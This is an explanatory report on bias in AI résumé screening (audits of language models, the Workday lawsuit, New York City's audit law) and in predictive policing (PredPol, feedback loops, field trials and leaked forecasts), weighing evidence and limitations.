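An experiment on human recruiters, published by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan in 2004, provides a baseline. They answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. Applicants with distinctively white names got 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names, with callback rates of about 9.7% and 6.5%, according to the summary in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026).

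Kline, Rose and Walters published a much larger version of the experiment in 2022, with about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) gives the penalty for a Black name as 2.1 percentage points. Gao and colleagues quote 1.6 points, after adjustment for employer and occupation. Keita and colleagues also cite a review of more than 140 experiments in 30 countries, which found that ethnic discrimination in hiring was widespread and had changed little over time.

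An audit of this kind measures only how a system responds to the signal the audit varies. Gaebler and colleagues imagine a program that removes names before rating applicants. It would pass a test based on names, but could still penalise a group through the remaining proxies for group membership.

### What audits of language models have found

Replacing the recruiter with a language model makes it practical to repeat the experiment hundreds of thousands of times. An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés with randomly assigned names. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, asked 22 models to choose between a man and a woman for jobs in 70 professions. The table compares their results with those of three other audits.

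| Audit | Models | Task | Result by race | Result by gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | 3 embedding models | Rank public résumés against a job description | Favoured white names in 85.1% of tests, Black names in 8.6% | Favoured male names in 51.9% of tests, female names in 11.1% |
| Gaebler and colleagues | 8, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet | Rate 801 real teaching applicants under changed names | Generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian versions moderately higher than white ones | Rated women moderately higher |
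| An and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Score invented résumés from 0 to 100 | Scored Black men 0.30 points below white men, but Black women 0.38 above them | Scored women 0.45 points higher |
| Rozado | 22 | Choose between two AI-written résumés | Not tested | Chose the woman 56.9% of the time |
| Gao and colleagues | 14 for race, 13 for gender | Say yes or no to an invented candidate for a real vacancy | GPT-3.5 favoured white names by 2.1 percentage points; the rest had no clear gap or favoured Black names by up to 3.0 | GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.9 points; the rest had no clear gap or favoured women by up to 5.8 |

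Wilson and Caliskan used models that turn a résumé and a job description into lists of numbers, as a word embedding does for a single word, and measured how closely the two lists matched. For each of three models and nine occupations, they took the top 10% of résumés and tested whether one group appeared significantly more often. White names did so in 85.1% of those tests, a figure that does not measure how large the difference was. The pattern was most consistent for Black men, whose résumés appeared significantly less often than white men's in every test comparing the two groups.

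The score gaps that An and colleagues found look small on a 100-point scale, but they can matter near a cut-off. If an employer interviewed everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of applicants would pass. Compared with similar white men, Black women would be 1.7 percentage points more likely to pass, white women 1.4 points more likely and Black men 1.4 points less likely. A simple comparison of Black and white applicants would almost have missed these differences, because the higher scores of Black women largely offset the lower scores of Black men. According to VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), all five models in the published version of the study favoured women, and most scored Black men below white men.

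Gao and colleagues followed the 2022 field experiment most closely. They built 24,024 pairs of candidates with the same education, work history, age and gender, one with a distinctively Black name and the other with a distinctively white one. They gave each model one candidate at a time and asked for a "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, favoured white names. Of the 13 newer models, seven favoured Black names by a margin that remained significant after correction for the number of models tested. Two more favoured Black names, but with weaker evidence, and four showed no clear gap.

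Gao and colleagues note that GPT-3.5's racial gap of 2.12 percentage points exceeds the 1.6 points they quote for human employers, but the comparison is misleading because GPT-3.5 approved 91% of candidates. At that rate, the impact ratio for Black candidates was about 0.98, compared with 0.67 for callbacks in the 2004 experiment. The largest gender gap, from Claude 3 Haiku, was more serious. The model approved only about a quarter of candidates, and its approval rate was 5.8 points higher for women than for men. This gives men an impact ratio of about 0.79, just below the four-fifths threshold.

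### Why the results conflict

Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to the age of the models, and suggest that changes in post-training caused it. OpenAI's models fit this account. GPT-3.5 favoured white names by 2.12 points, GPT-4o-mini favoured Black names by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4-mini had no clear gap. But a single model from 2023 is weak evidence for a difference between generations.

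Two of the other audits also tested GPT-3.5. It favoured men when Gao and colleagues asked for a yes or no, but favoured women when An and colleagues asked for a score and when Gaebler and colleagues asked for a rating. OpenAI released several versions of GPT-3.5, which may explain some of the difference. But a model's age cannot fully explain which sex it favours if models of the same generation favour men in some tests and women in others.

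Gao and colleagues also report that models that favour Black names tend to favour women, which would be consistent with a common cause in post-training. That correlation depends almost entirely on GPT-3.5. For the other 12 models tested on both race and gender, the correlation calculated from the published figures is close to zero.

The measured bias depends heavily on whether a model scores candidates separately or compares them. The 22 models Rozado tested chose the woman in 56.9% of pairs, although each pair appeared twice with the names swapped, so that men and women had the same qualifications. When the models scored the same résumés one at a time, the gap was negligible. One likely reason is that scoring allows ties. If a model would give two candidates 8 out of 10, even a slight preference can decide the outcome when it has to choose between them. Most employers eventually have to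 make such a choice, so a test that only scores candidates separately can understate the effect of bias on who gets hired.

Comparing candidates also introduces a bias based on the order in which they appear. In Rozado's study, models chose the candidate listed first in the prompt 63.5% of the time. *Fragile preferences* found that position generally had a stronger effect than gender or names. An employer can reduce this bias by presenting each pair in both orders.

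The direction of a model's racial bias can also depend on whether it scores or ranks résumés. In *FAIRE* (2025), GPT-4o favoured Asian candidates when it scored résumés, particularly for IT jobs. When it ranked résumés, it placed Black candidates well ahead of Native American candidates.

Names are an imperfect signal of race. Wilson and Caliskan first chose white names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large text collection as the Black male names, to reflect the sizes of the two populations. When they used white names as rare as the Black ones, the result reversed, and the models favoured Black names in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%. The original result may therefore have depended more on how common the names were than on race. This weakens the claim that the models had learned a general preference for white people, but the original result still matters in practice because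 real white applicants are more likely to have names that are common in text.

Some model preferences are for individual names rather than demographic groups. In *Fragile preferences*, Claude 3 Haiku chose "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 64% of comparisons, although the researchers had picked names to avoid racial or ethnic cues. In an audit with only a few names per group, a preference like this could look like racial bias. Names can also suggest education, income and citizenship, so even a well-designed test with many names may partly measure class.

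Prompts can matter too, though Gaebler and colleagues found much the same pattern after rewording theirs, telling GPT-3.5 to follow anti-discrimination guidance, and moving the job to a mostly white district in West Virginia. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found larger effects when they added company names, descriptions of company culture and instructions such as accepting only the top 10% of candidates. The differences in interview rates reached 12 percentage points. According to Keita and colleagues, this bias favoured Black and female candidates. Gao and colleagues told their models little about each vacancy beyond the company, job title and location, so the small gaps they found may not carry over to a real hiring system.

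A model can favour women in one decision and men in another. Keita and colleagues made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, with the same work history, education and skills but different signals of gender and ethnicity. Five models estimated salaries, each asked to act as an ordinary recruiter and, separately, as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for men, by 0.98% to 2.82%. As an ordinary recruiter, GPT-4o-mini estimated that the male versions would earn $899 more, although it had favoured women by 1.85 points in the yes-or-no test.

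Part of the salary gap came from wording the researchers had added, which described women with words such as "understanding" and men with words such as "technical". In a separate test, 300 résumés used identical descriptions for men and women. Male names, titles and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models acting as ordinary recruiters, but in one of four acting as senior experts. A screening model could therefore pass a fairness test on whom it selects and still suggest lower pay for women.

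### Unstable decisions that average out

A model can show no average bias and still treat individuals differently because of their names. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-oss-120b showed no clear racial gap, but in 2,803 of 24,024 pairs it approved one candidate and rejected the other. It approved about 13% of candidates, so more than two in five approvals went to someone whose counterpart it had rejected. Some of these differences may be random, because models can give different answers to the same request. The audit did not repeat identical profiles to measure how often this happened.

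Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, studied nearly one million résumé summaries written by four models. When the candidate's name changed, the facts stayed largely the same, but the words of praise or criticism varied, mostly in a small number of extreme cases. In a simulated hiring process, this variation made decisions less stable without consistently favouring one group, so an ordinary fairness test could miss it.

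*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) tested models on résumés written so that one candidate was clearly better qualified. Many models could not consistently choose that candidate. When two candidates were equally qualified, the models often picked one instead of declining to choose, and they selected candidates from different groups at different rates.

### Whether favouring a disadvantaged group is unfair

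Most of these audits found some preference for women, and several found a preference for Black applicants. Gao and colleagues consider these preferences as unacceptable as bias against the same groups, because a screener should treat people equally whatever their race or gender. A man who misses an interview because of his name loses an opportunity for a reason unrelated to the job, and he may have had no part in past discrimination. American law also prohibits hiring decisions based on race or sex, whichever group they favour.

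The opposing answer is that if human recruiters tend to prefer white or male applicants, software with the opposite preference could make people's chances more equal across the labour market as a whole. An and colleagues see potential for language models to reduce gender bias in this way. One could also argue that an applicant who earned the same qualifications despite greater obstacles is likely to be stronger than their résumé suggests.

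At the rates these audits found, the software's slight preference for Black applicants would offset little of human recruiters' preference for white ones. Suppose that software approves 44.5% of Black applicants and 43.5% of white ones, roughly as DeepSeek-V3.1 did in the test by Gao and colleagues. Human recruiters then call back the approved applicants at the rates from the 2004 experiment. Out of 1,000 applicants from each group, 29 Black applicants and 42 white ones would get a call. The software would raise the impact ratio only from 0.67 to 0.69.

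These preferences also vary with the model, the prompt and the task, and they do not reliably benefit people who face discrimination. In the tests by An and colleagues, for example, Black men did worse than white men. An employer can argue for a deliberate policy with the stated aim of counteracting past discrimination, but a preference that nobody chose or measured is hard to justify, even for someone who supports such policies.

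### The case against Workday

The most prominent legal challenge to a deployed system is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the software company in 2023, alleging that its algorithm discriminated against him on all three grounds (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026).

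In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for other applicants to join the age discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that in June 2026 the judge also allowed claims under California law to proceed, because Workday has its headquarters in the state.

Workday is now trying to stop applicants from suing as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises two filings of 10 November. One opposes nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability claims, which Workday says could include millions of people. The other asks the judge to break up the existing age group, arguing in part that there is no evidence Workday's AI scored the people in it. The hearing on that request is set for 9 March 2027, according to Mills's *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000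 Workday Claims* (2026). If Workday wins, the 15,000 people in the age group would have to sue individually.

Bot Mutiny reports that Workday argues it only supplies the software and made none of the hiring decisions at issue. The dispute concerns three features. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says that two companies built these features using different training data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them.

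Those facts, if true, would also complicate any finding about bias, because three features trained on different data could have different biases, and unequal outcomes could come from an employer's settings or recruiters. The court has so far ruled on which claims can proceed and who can join them, but not on whether Workday's software discriminates. Mobley's rejections alone cannot show that it does.

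### New York City's audit law

New York City has tried to make employers publish evidence about their tools. Local Law 144 bars employers in the city from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion without a bias audit and notices to applicants. The city passed the law in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*.

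An independent auditor must calculate impact ratios by race and gender, and the results must be public. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls these reports disparate impact audits instead of bias audits, because they measure only one kind of bias, and only by race and gender. The audits don't cover age or disability, two of the grounds in the Workday case. Gaebler and colleagues note that the law doesn't require employers to act on a gap that an audit reveals.

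Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Researchers found only 19 published audits from the law's first six months. This could mean that few employers used such tools, that many thought the law did not apply to them, or that many ignored it. Outsiders can't tell which, because the employer publishes nothing in all three cases.

The New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations where the city had found one.

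The city had trouble detecting violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or publish an audit, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Applicants often don't know that software has screened them, so they have little reason to complain. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that the city has promised to adopt most of the auditors' recommendations.

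### Evidence from real applicants

*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) is one of the few studies that compare hiring software with what happened to real applicants. According to a summary by Paper Notes, researchers at the hiring software company Eightfold removed names and contact details from real résumés, then gave the résumés to eight general language models and to Eightfold's own scoring model, Match Score. They counted candidates who scored above the median as selected. The researchers concluded that the general models were less accurate and more biased than Match Score.

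Eightfold has a commercial interest in that conclusion. The study's measure of accuracy is also a problem, because it counts a selection as correct if the candidate later got an interview, an offer or a job. A model that copied biased recruiters would score well. If any of the recruiters in the study had seen a Match Score before deciding, the measure would also favour Eightfold's model. Blind-graded work samples would give a fairer test.

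Recruiters who make the final decision do not necessarily correct an AI tool's biased recommendations. In an experiment at the University of Washington, 528 people chose between white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men for jobs. They showed little bias on their own, but when a simulated AI system made biased recommendations, their choices mirrored its bias.

In 2024, Wilson and Caliskan knew of no external audit of race or gender bias in a commercial AI résumé screener. They cite one audit, done with a vendor's cooperation, that found no adverse impact, but its assumptions make the result hard to generalise. Since then, most of the published evidence has come from researchers who wrote their own prompts and tested general models. To assess a deployed screener, researchers would need its scores, the applicants' race and gender, the employer's settings and decisions, and an independent measure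 of who could do the job. Vendors and employers hold most of this information and make very little of it public.

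## Predictive policing

Some predictive policing software forecasts where crime will happen, typically by marking a few small squares on a map for officers to visit during a shift. Other systems score people by how likely they are to commit a crime or, in some cases, to become the victim of one. Police may respond to a high score by visiting the person to warn them, checking on them repeatedly or offering help. A bad location forecast brings extra police attention to everyone on a street, while a bad score singles out one person, who may never learn of the score.

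The best-known product for forecasting places was PredPol, which professors at UCLA developed and released in 2011. It borrows a model of earthquakes, on the theory that a burglary makes further burglaries nearby more likely for a while, as an earthquake does with aftershocks. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give its formula for the expected rate of crime in one square at time t:

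λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the square's background rate, and the sum adds a temporary increase for each earlier crime, recorded at time tᵢ. θ is the average number of follow-on crimes each crime triggers, and ω sets how quickly the extra risk fades. If θ were 0.3 and ω were 0.1 per day, a burglary would at first add 0.03 expected crimes per day, and that increase would halve every week.

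The formula does not use race, but in a segregated city the location of a square is a proxy for its residents' race. According to The Markup (2021), an American news organisation that investigated the software, the company said that leaving race out removed the possibility of the civil rights violations seen with other systems. The forecasts can also be no better than the police records, because every tᵢ is a crime that police recorded.

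### What a crime record measures

A burglary usually gets into police records because the victim calls, whether or not any officer was nearby. Drug possession has no victim to report it, so most recorded offences are ones police found by stopping and searching people. The number of drug arrests in a neighbourhood therefore depends heavily on how many officers work there and whom they choose to search. Using those arrests to measure drug crime introduces label bias, the same problem that affected the rearrest figures in the COMPAS dispute.

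Victims' reports are less sensitive to patrols, but they are also biased. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) cites a federal report in which only 41% of victims of violent crime had told the police. White victims were less likely to do so than Black or Hispanic victims. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, suggest that trust in the police affects reporting, and that for many crimes the public's choices may distort the records more than police choices do.

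Arrest records may also understate crime in poor areas. Ziosi and Pruss (2024), in *Evidence of What, for Whom?*, describe a Chicago study by Rotaru and colleagues that compared recorded crimes with arrests. When crime rose in wealthier areas, arrests rose too. In poorer areas, arrests fell although crime did not. The researchers attributed this to police giving priority to wealthier neighbourhoods because resources were limited. A model trained on those arrests could lead police to send too few officers to poor areas, which would also be unfair to residents.

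### Two districts with the same amount of crime

Suppose districts A and B have the same amount of crime, but police have recorded 600 offences in A and 400 in B because they used to patrol A more. Officers now make 1,000 patrols a year and record an average of one offence per patrol in either district. The table shows how the running total changes under two rules for assigning patrols.

| | A | B | A's share |
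|---|---|---|---|
| Past records | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| Patrols follow the recorded shares, after 1 year | 1,200 | 800 | 60% |
| Patrols follow the recorded shares, after 10 years | 6,600 | 4,400 | 60% |
| All patrols go to the higher count, after 1 year | 1,600 | 400 | 80% |
| All patrols go to the higher count, after 10 years | 10,600 | 400 | 96% |

Under the first rule, the false 60/40 split persists while the gap between the districts grows each year, from 200 offences to 2,200. An analyst who knew nothing about the patrols would take this as strong evidence that A has more crime. Under the second rule, the new data include no offences from B, so a model trained only on the past year would predict no crime there.

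Reports from the public can break the loop. If residents of each district also report 500 offences a year, the first year under the proportional rule adds 1,100 records in A and 900 in B, and A's share of the total then falls gradually towards 50%. This works only if people in both districts report crime equally often. If residents of B report 300 offences instead of 500, A's share settles at 62.5%, which is its share of reports rather than its share of crimes.

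### The urn model

Patrols don't find exactly one offence each, so Ensign and colleagues included chance in their model. The model uses an urn with one ball for each recorded offence, red for district A and black for district B. Each day an officer draws a ball, puts it back, and patrols the district of that colour. If the officer discovers a crime there, the officer adds another ball of that colour to the urn. The proportion of red balls represents the police's current estimate of A's share of crime.

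When both districts have the same crime rate, the proportion of red balls settles at a random value from a Beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of balls. The true crime rate has no effect on that value. With 600 red and 400 black balls at the start, the final proportion lies between 57% and 63% in 95% of cases. With only 6 red and 4 black, it could plausibly end up anywhere from 30% to 86%. A district could therefore get most of the patrols indefinitely because of a few chance discoveries at the beginning. If the officer instead chose a district by tossing a fair coin each day, the records would eventually show that the two districts had equal crime rates.

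The result is worse when crime rates differ between areas. Suppose a patrol discovers a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. Ensign and colleagues judge a forecast by whether it sends patrols in proportion to crime, so B should get 52.4% of them. But B would then produce 54.8% of the new records, because it has more patrols and each one is slightly more likely to discover a crime. Those records raise B's share again, and the process continues until B gets all the patrols.

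That is the outcome in the very long run, but the starting records can matter more in practice. If district A, which has less crime, starts with 600 of the 1,000 records, police would have to log roughly 70,000 crimes before the two districts had equal numbers of records. Until then, A would get most of the patrols.

### Correcting the records

Ensign and colleagues propose correcting the data without changing the software. Whenever officers discover a crime, the police discard the record with a probability equal to the district's share of patrols. Suppose again that A gets 600 of 1,000 patrols and B gets 400, and that each patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime. Officers find 60 crimes in A and keep 40% of the records, which leaves 24. They find 40 in B and keep 60%, which also leaves 24. The new data are equal for the two districts and gradually outweigh the old 60/40 split. To avoid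 discarding about half of the records, police could keep them all and divide each district's count by its share of patrols, which gives 100 for both.

Crimes that the public reports don't need this correction, because they don't depend on where officers were. Including them also makes the problem much smaller. In one test, Ensign and colleagues used estimates of drug use in two areas of Oakland, California, where the area with more drug use should have received 56.7% of the patrols. With discovered crimes alone, that area ended up with all the patrols. When reported and discovered crimes count equally, their formula gives it about 60%, which is still slightly too high.

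The correction works only if police record where they patrolled, which many forces do poorly, and keep visiting every district, since no calculation can recover crimes from a place where nobody looked. It also assumes that officers are equally good at finding crime everywhere. If they search people in A more readily than people in B, the corrected records will still exaggerate crime in A. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might fail when discoveries and reports do not track the true crime rate.

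### Simulations of real cities

Lum and Isaac ran the best-known simulation of predictive policing, using data from Oakland. They estimated where drug users lived by combining a national health survey with a model of the city's population. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two mostly non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere. They then used the arrest records to run PredPol's published algorithm for every day of 2011. The algorithm would have sent police to Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups.

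Lum and Isaac then tested for a feedback loop by adding 20% to the crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent police and feeding the extra crimes back into it. The algorithm gave increasingly high odds that most of the crime was in the places it had already picked.

The survey shows where drug users live, which may not be where they buy, carry or sell drugs. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the researchers' own organisation, responds that about 65% of the incidents concerned possession, which is more likely than selling to happen near home. The feedback result does not depend on the survey, as the FAQ also points out, but it does depend on the assumption that extra patrols find 20% more crime. The larger limitation is the choice of drug offences, which are close to the worst case for label bias, whereas most systems that forecast places use crimes that the public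 reports.

Predictive policing systems that rely only on victims' reports can also be biased. Akpinar and colleagues (2021) simulated such a system for Bogotá. According to the summary in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026), the models predicted fewer hot spots in districts where victims reported less, whatever the actual crime rate. In this case, victims in places with low trust in the police get less protection. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights also simulated predictive policing, in *Bias in Algorithms* (2022), and found that feedback loops can form.

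Semsar and colleagues asked whether hot-spot policing, the older method, was any better. It sends officers to places where recorded crimes cluster, without modelling how risk changes over time. The researchers simulated 300 days in Baltimore with PredPol's algorithm and two hot-spot maps, one using a month of records and the other at least a year. Each officer had a 50% chance of detecting a crime in the same neighbourhood, so two officers would detect it 75% of the time. The eight scenarios varied the number of officers, the type of crime and whether the public reported any crimes.

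PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight scenarios. In six, it also had the smallest gap in policing relative to crime between Black and white neighbourhoods. But its allocation of officers across neighbourhoods became more unequal over time in all eight scenarios, compared with six for the one-month map and three for the map covering a longer period. PredPol might therefore have lost its advantage in a longer simulation.

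The direction of the bias depended on which crimes the data included. When PredPol used only aggravated assaults, its targeting shifted towards Black neighbourhoods, but with all crimes it shifted towards white neighbourhoods in most scenarios. The simulation treated Baltimore's police records as a complete list of crimes and assumed that people reported crime equally often everywhere. It can therefore show the bias that a feedback loop adds to the records, but not how biased they already were.

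Barman and Barman (2026), in *Unmasking Algorithmic Bias in Predictive Policing*, also report that the direction of bias varied between cities and years, but their figures are hard to trust. For Baltimore in 2019, the average detection rate for Black residents is 15,714 times the rate for white residents in one table and about 0.08 times that rate in another, with what appear to be the same settings.

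### A field trial in Los Angeles

The best evidence on how real officers behave comes from an experiment in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map of 20 squares, each 500 feet across, to patrol in their spare time on shift. The map came at random from either PredPol's algorithm or human crime analysts, and the officers didn't know which. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared arrests on days with the algorithm's maps to arrests on days with the analysts' maps.

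In the table, Black people's share is the percentage of arrests of Black, Latino and white people combined.

| | Foothill | North Hollywood | Southwest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black people's share of arrests, analyst days | 11.5% | 14.9% | 66.4% |
| Black people's share of arrests, algorithm days | 10.8% | 14.9% | 67.3% |
| Arrests inside the squares, analyst days | 33 | 34 | 102 |
| Arrests inside the squares, algorithm days | 61 | 57 | 208 |
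| Arrests per 100 reported crimes in the squares, analyst days | 14.9 | 7.0 | 10.3 |
| Arrests per 100 reported crimes in the squares, algorithm days | 8.5 | 5.6 | 10.7 |

The algorithm made no clear difference to the number or racial mix of arrests across each division, but arrests inside the selected squares roughly doubled on days when the algorithm chose them instead of analysts. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm being better at picking squares with more crime, and the number of arrests per reported crime was similar or lower. The increase still affects people who live in those squares. In Southwest, arrests of Black people inside the squares rose from 71 on analyst days to 158 on algorithm days.

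The finding of no racial difference is much better supported for whole divisions, which had thousands of arrests, than for the squares. In Southwest's squares, Black people's share of arrests was 70% on analyst days and 76% on algorithm days. This gap could easily be chance, but with so few arrests, the true increase could be as large as 17 percentage points.

The trial was also a favourable test because it targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which victims usually report. Brantingham and colleagues warn that the result might not hold for arrests or for crimes that police have more discretion to pursue. They counted arrests but not stops and searches. Since the algorithm took turns with the analysts, the experiment can't show what happens when a force follows the forecasts every day for years. The Markup identifies the researchers as PredPol's founders, who had a stake in the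 result, although the random choice of maps makes the comparison hard to manipulate.

### The leaked forecasts

Outsiders could not examine PredPol's forecasts until journalists found millions of them on an unprotected server. The Markup analysed 5.9 million, covering 38 American cities and counties between 2018 and 2021. In each place, it compared residents of the neighbourhoods that had the most forecasts with the population as a whole. Black residents were over-represented in these neighbourhoods in 25 of the 38 places, Latino residents in 21, white residents in eight and low-income households in 27.

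The racial disparity in forecasts was often greater when examined block by block. The Markup found 46 mostly white neighbourhoods whose population had changed little since the last census with detailed figures. In 36 of them, the forecasts fell most often on the blocks with more Black or Latino residents. In one neighbourhood of 1,810 people in Jacksonville, Texas, the software predicted crimes 12,187 times in under two years, or 19 times a day. The software's maker said that Jacksonville had been using too many daily shifts, which produced extra forecasts.

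These figures show that the forecasts were unequal, but not that biased records caused the inequality. Some of the neighbourhoods may simply have had more burglaries. The company's chief executive made a similar argument about a 2018 study of Indianapolis, led by one of PredPol's founders, which estimated that Latino residents would get two to four times as much patrolling as white residents. The researchers had found a way to narrow the gap that made the forecasts somewhat less accurate. The company did not adopt it, and the chief executive said the change would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims.

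It is also unclear how much the forecasts changed what police did. In the 11 places that supplied arrest records, arrests in the marked areas were equally common whether or not the software had predicted a crime that day. Almost every department refused to show where its officers had gone.

Officials in Plainfield, New Jersey, said they had rarely if ever used the forecasts they paid for. That made the city a good place to test accuracy, because patrols could not have prevented the predicted crimes. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023) reports that fewer than 100 of 23,631 forecasts matched a crime that someone later reported. The success rate was 0.6% for robberies and aggravated assaults and 0.1% for burglaries.

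The Markup's conclusion that the software was only slightly better than throwing darts at a map is too harsh for robberies and assaults, which are very unlikely to happen in any one small square during any one shift. Plainfield covers about six square miles, or roughly 460 squares of the size used in the test, and had 139 robberies and assaults in 297 days. A randomly chosen square would therefore have had a success rate of about 0.05%, and the software did around ten times better. Its burglary forecasts were only about twice as good as chance.

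Predictions ten times better than chance may still be of little use to police. In a Seattle study that The Markup cites, half of all recorded incidents happened on 4.5% of the city's blocks, so an officer who patrolled only those blocks would also do about 11 times better than chance. The police chief of Elgin, Illinois, which had dropped the software, wrote that many officers thought they could make similar predictions from experience.

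### Scores for people

Chicago's Strategic Subject List, the best-known system for scoring people, ran from 2012 to 2019 and estimated each person's risk of being involved in a shooting, as either the shooter or the victim. In 2013, when about 400 people were on the list, a police commander visited one of them, Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old Black man with no violent criminal record, to warn him not to commit any more crimes. By 2016, more than 280,000 people had scores high enough to attract the department's attention, according to *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, a review by the R Street Institute, an American think tank.

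The Chicago Sun-Times found that 85% of the people with the highest scores were Black men. This alone doesn't prove that the list was biased, because Black men in Chicago are much more likely than other residents to be shot. The stronger criticism is based on an evaluation of the first version by the research organisation RAND, which found that people on the list were more likely to be arrested but no less likely to be shot.

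Arrests can create a feedback loop for a person, as they can for a district. If a high score draws police attention that leads to an arrest, the arrest can raise the score. Chicago's inspector general criticised the programme for unreliable scores and for attaching consequences to arrests that had never led to a conviction.

In Pasco County, Florida, the sheriff's office sent deputies more than 12,500 times to check on people its system had flagged. At least a tenth of the people on the list were children. Former deputies said they had orders to pressure people until they moved away or sued. In a 2024 settlement, the office admitted violating residents' constitutional rights, paid four of them a total of $105,000 and agreed to end the programme permanently. Much of the harm came from what deputies did with the list, so better data would not have prevented it. The R Street Institute contrasts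 Pasco with focused deterrence, in which police give the people at highest risk a warning and offers of help. Most evaluations of that approach have found less violence.

Poor-quality records are a problem for both kinds of system. Richardson and colleagues (2019) studied American police forces that had used or developed predictive tools while under official scrutiny for biased or unlawful policing. They called the resulting records "dirty data". Their study is strong evidence that forces had biased records available to train such tools, but they did not measure whether the forecasts treated people unequally.

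### What to compare the software with

Defenders of predictive policing say critics hold it to an impossible standard. Police have to patrol somewhere, and without the software they would rely on officers' judgement or a hot-spot map, both of which draw on the same flawed records. Lum and Isaac themselves acknowledge that human analysts have often used these data, with discriminatory results. Brantingham and colleagues add that police might be negligent if they had accurate forecasts and ignored them for fear of bias.

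This is the right comparison for a police chief choosing between two ways of planning patrols, and the evidence from Los Angeles and Baltimore does not clearly show that the software was less fair than the alternatives. The comparison does less to answer residents who think the existing patrols are already unfair. Brantingham and colleagues say that their experiment cannot show whether the arrests under either method were biased. Software can also make an unfair pattern harder to challenge, because a forecast may look scientific and neutral even when it repeats a decision that a chief could be asked to justify.

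There is also little evidence that the software reduces crime more than a simple map does. In the Los Angeles trial, crime fell by an average of 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and 3.5% with the analysts'. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, presents the 7.4% as the improvement over the analysts, but Brantingham and colleagues say the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm reduced crime more. RAND's randomised trial of a different model in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful fall in property crime. A 2024 review screened 161 studies of forecasts of where crime will occur, and only six met its strictest standard of evidence.

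Another method, risk terrain modelling, has a better record. It identifies features of a place that tend to attract crime, such as liquor shops, bus stops and empty buildings, and the R Street Institute reports that several cities reduced crime by acting on the results. A city can board up a building instead of searching the people outside it. However, analysts decide which features matter by comparing them with past crime records, so label bias can still affect the forecasts.

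### Where police use these tools now

Many of the best-known American programmes have ended. Los Angeles shut down its system for scoring people in 2019 and dropped PredPol in 2020, after its inspector general found too little data to show that PredPol reduced crime. Santa Cruz, California, where PredPol began, became the first American city to ban predictive policing in 2020. PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and planned to close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which sells gunshot detectors, hired Geolitica's engineers and moved its customers to a similar product, but said it had not bought the forecasting code. R Street Institute says in its 2026 review that standalone products have mostly faded, while broader police software increasingly includes forecasts of both places and people.

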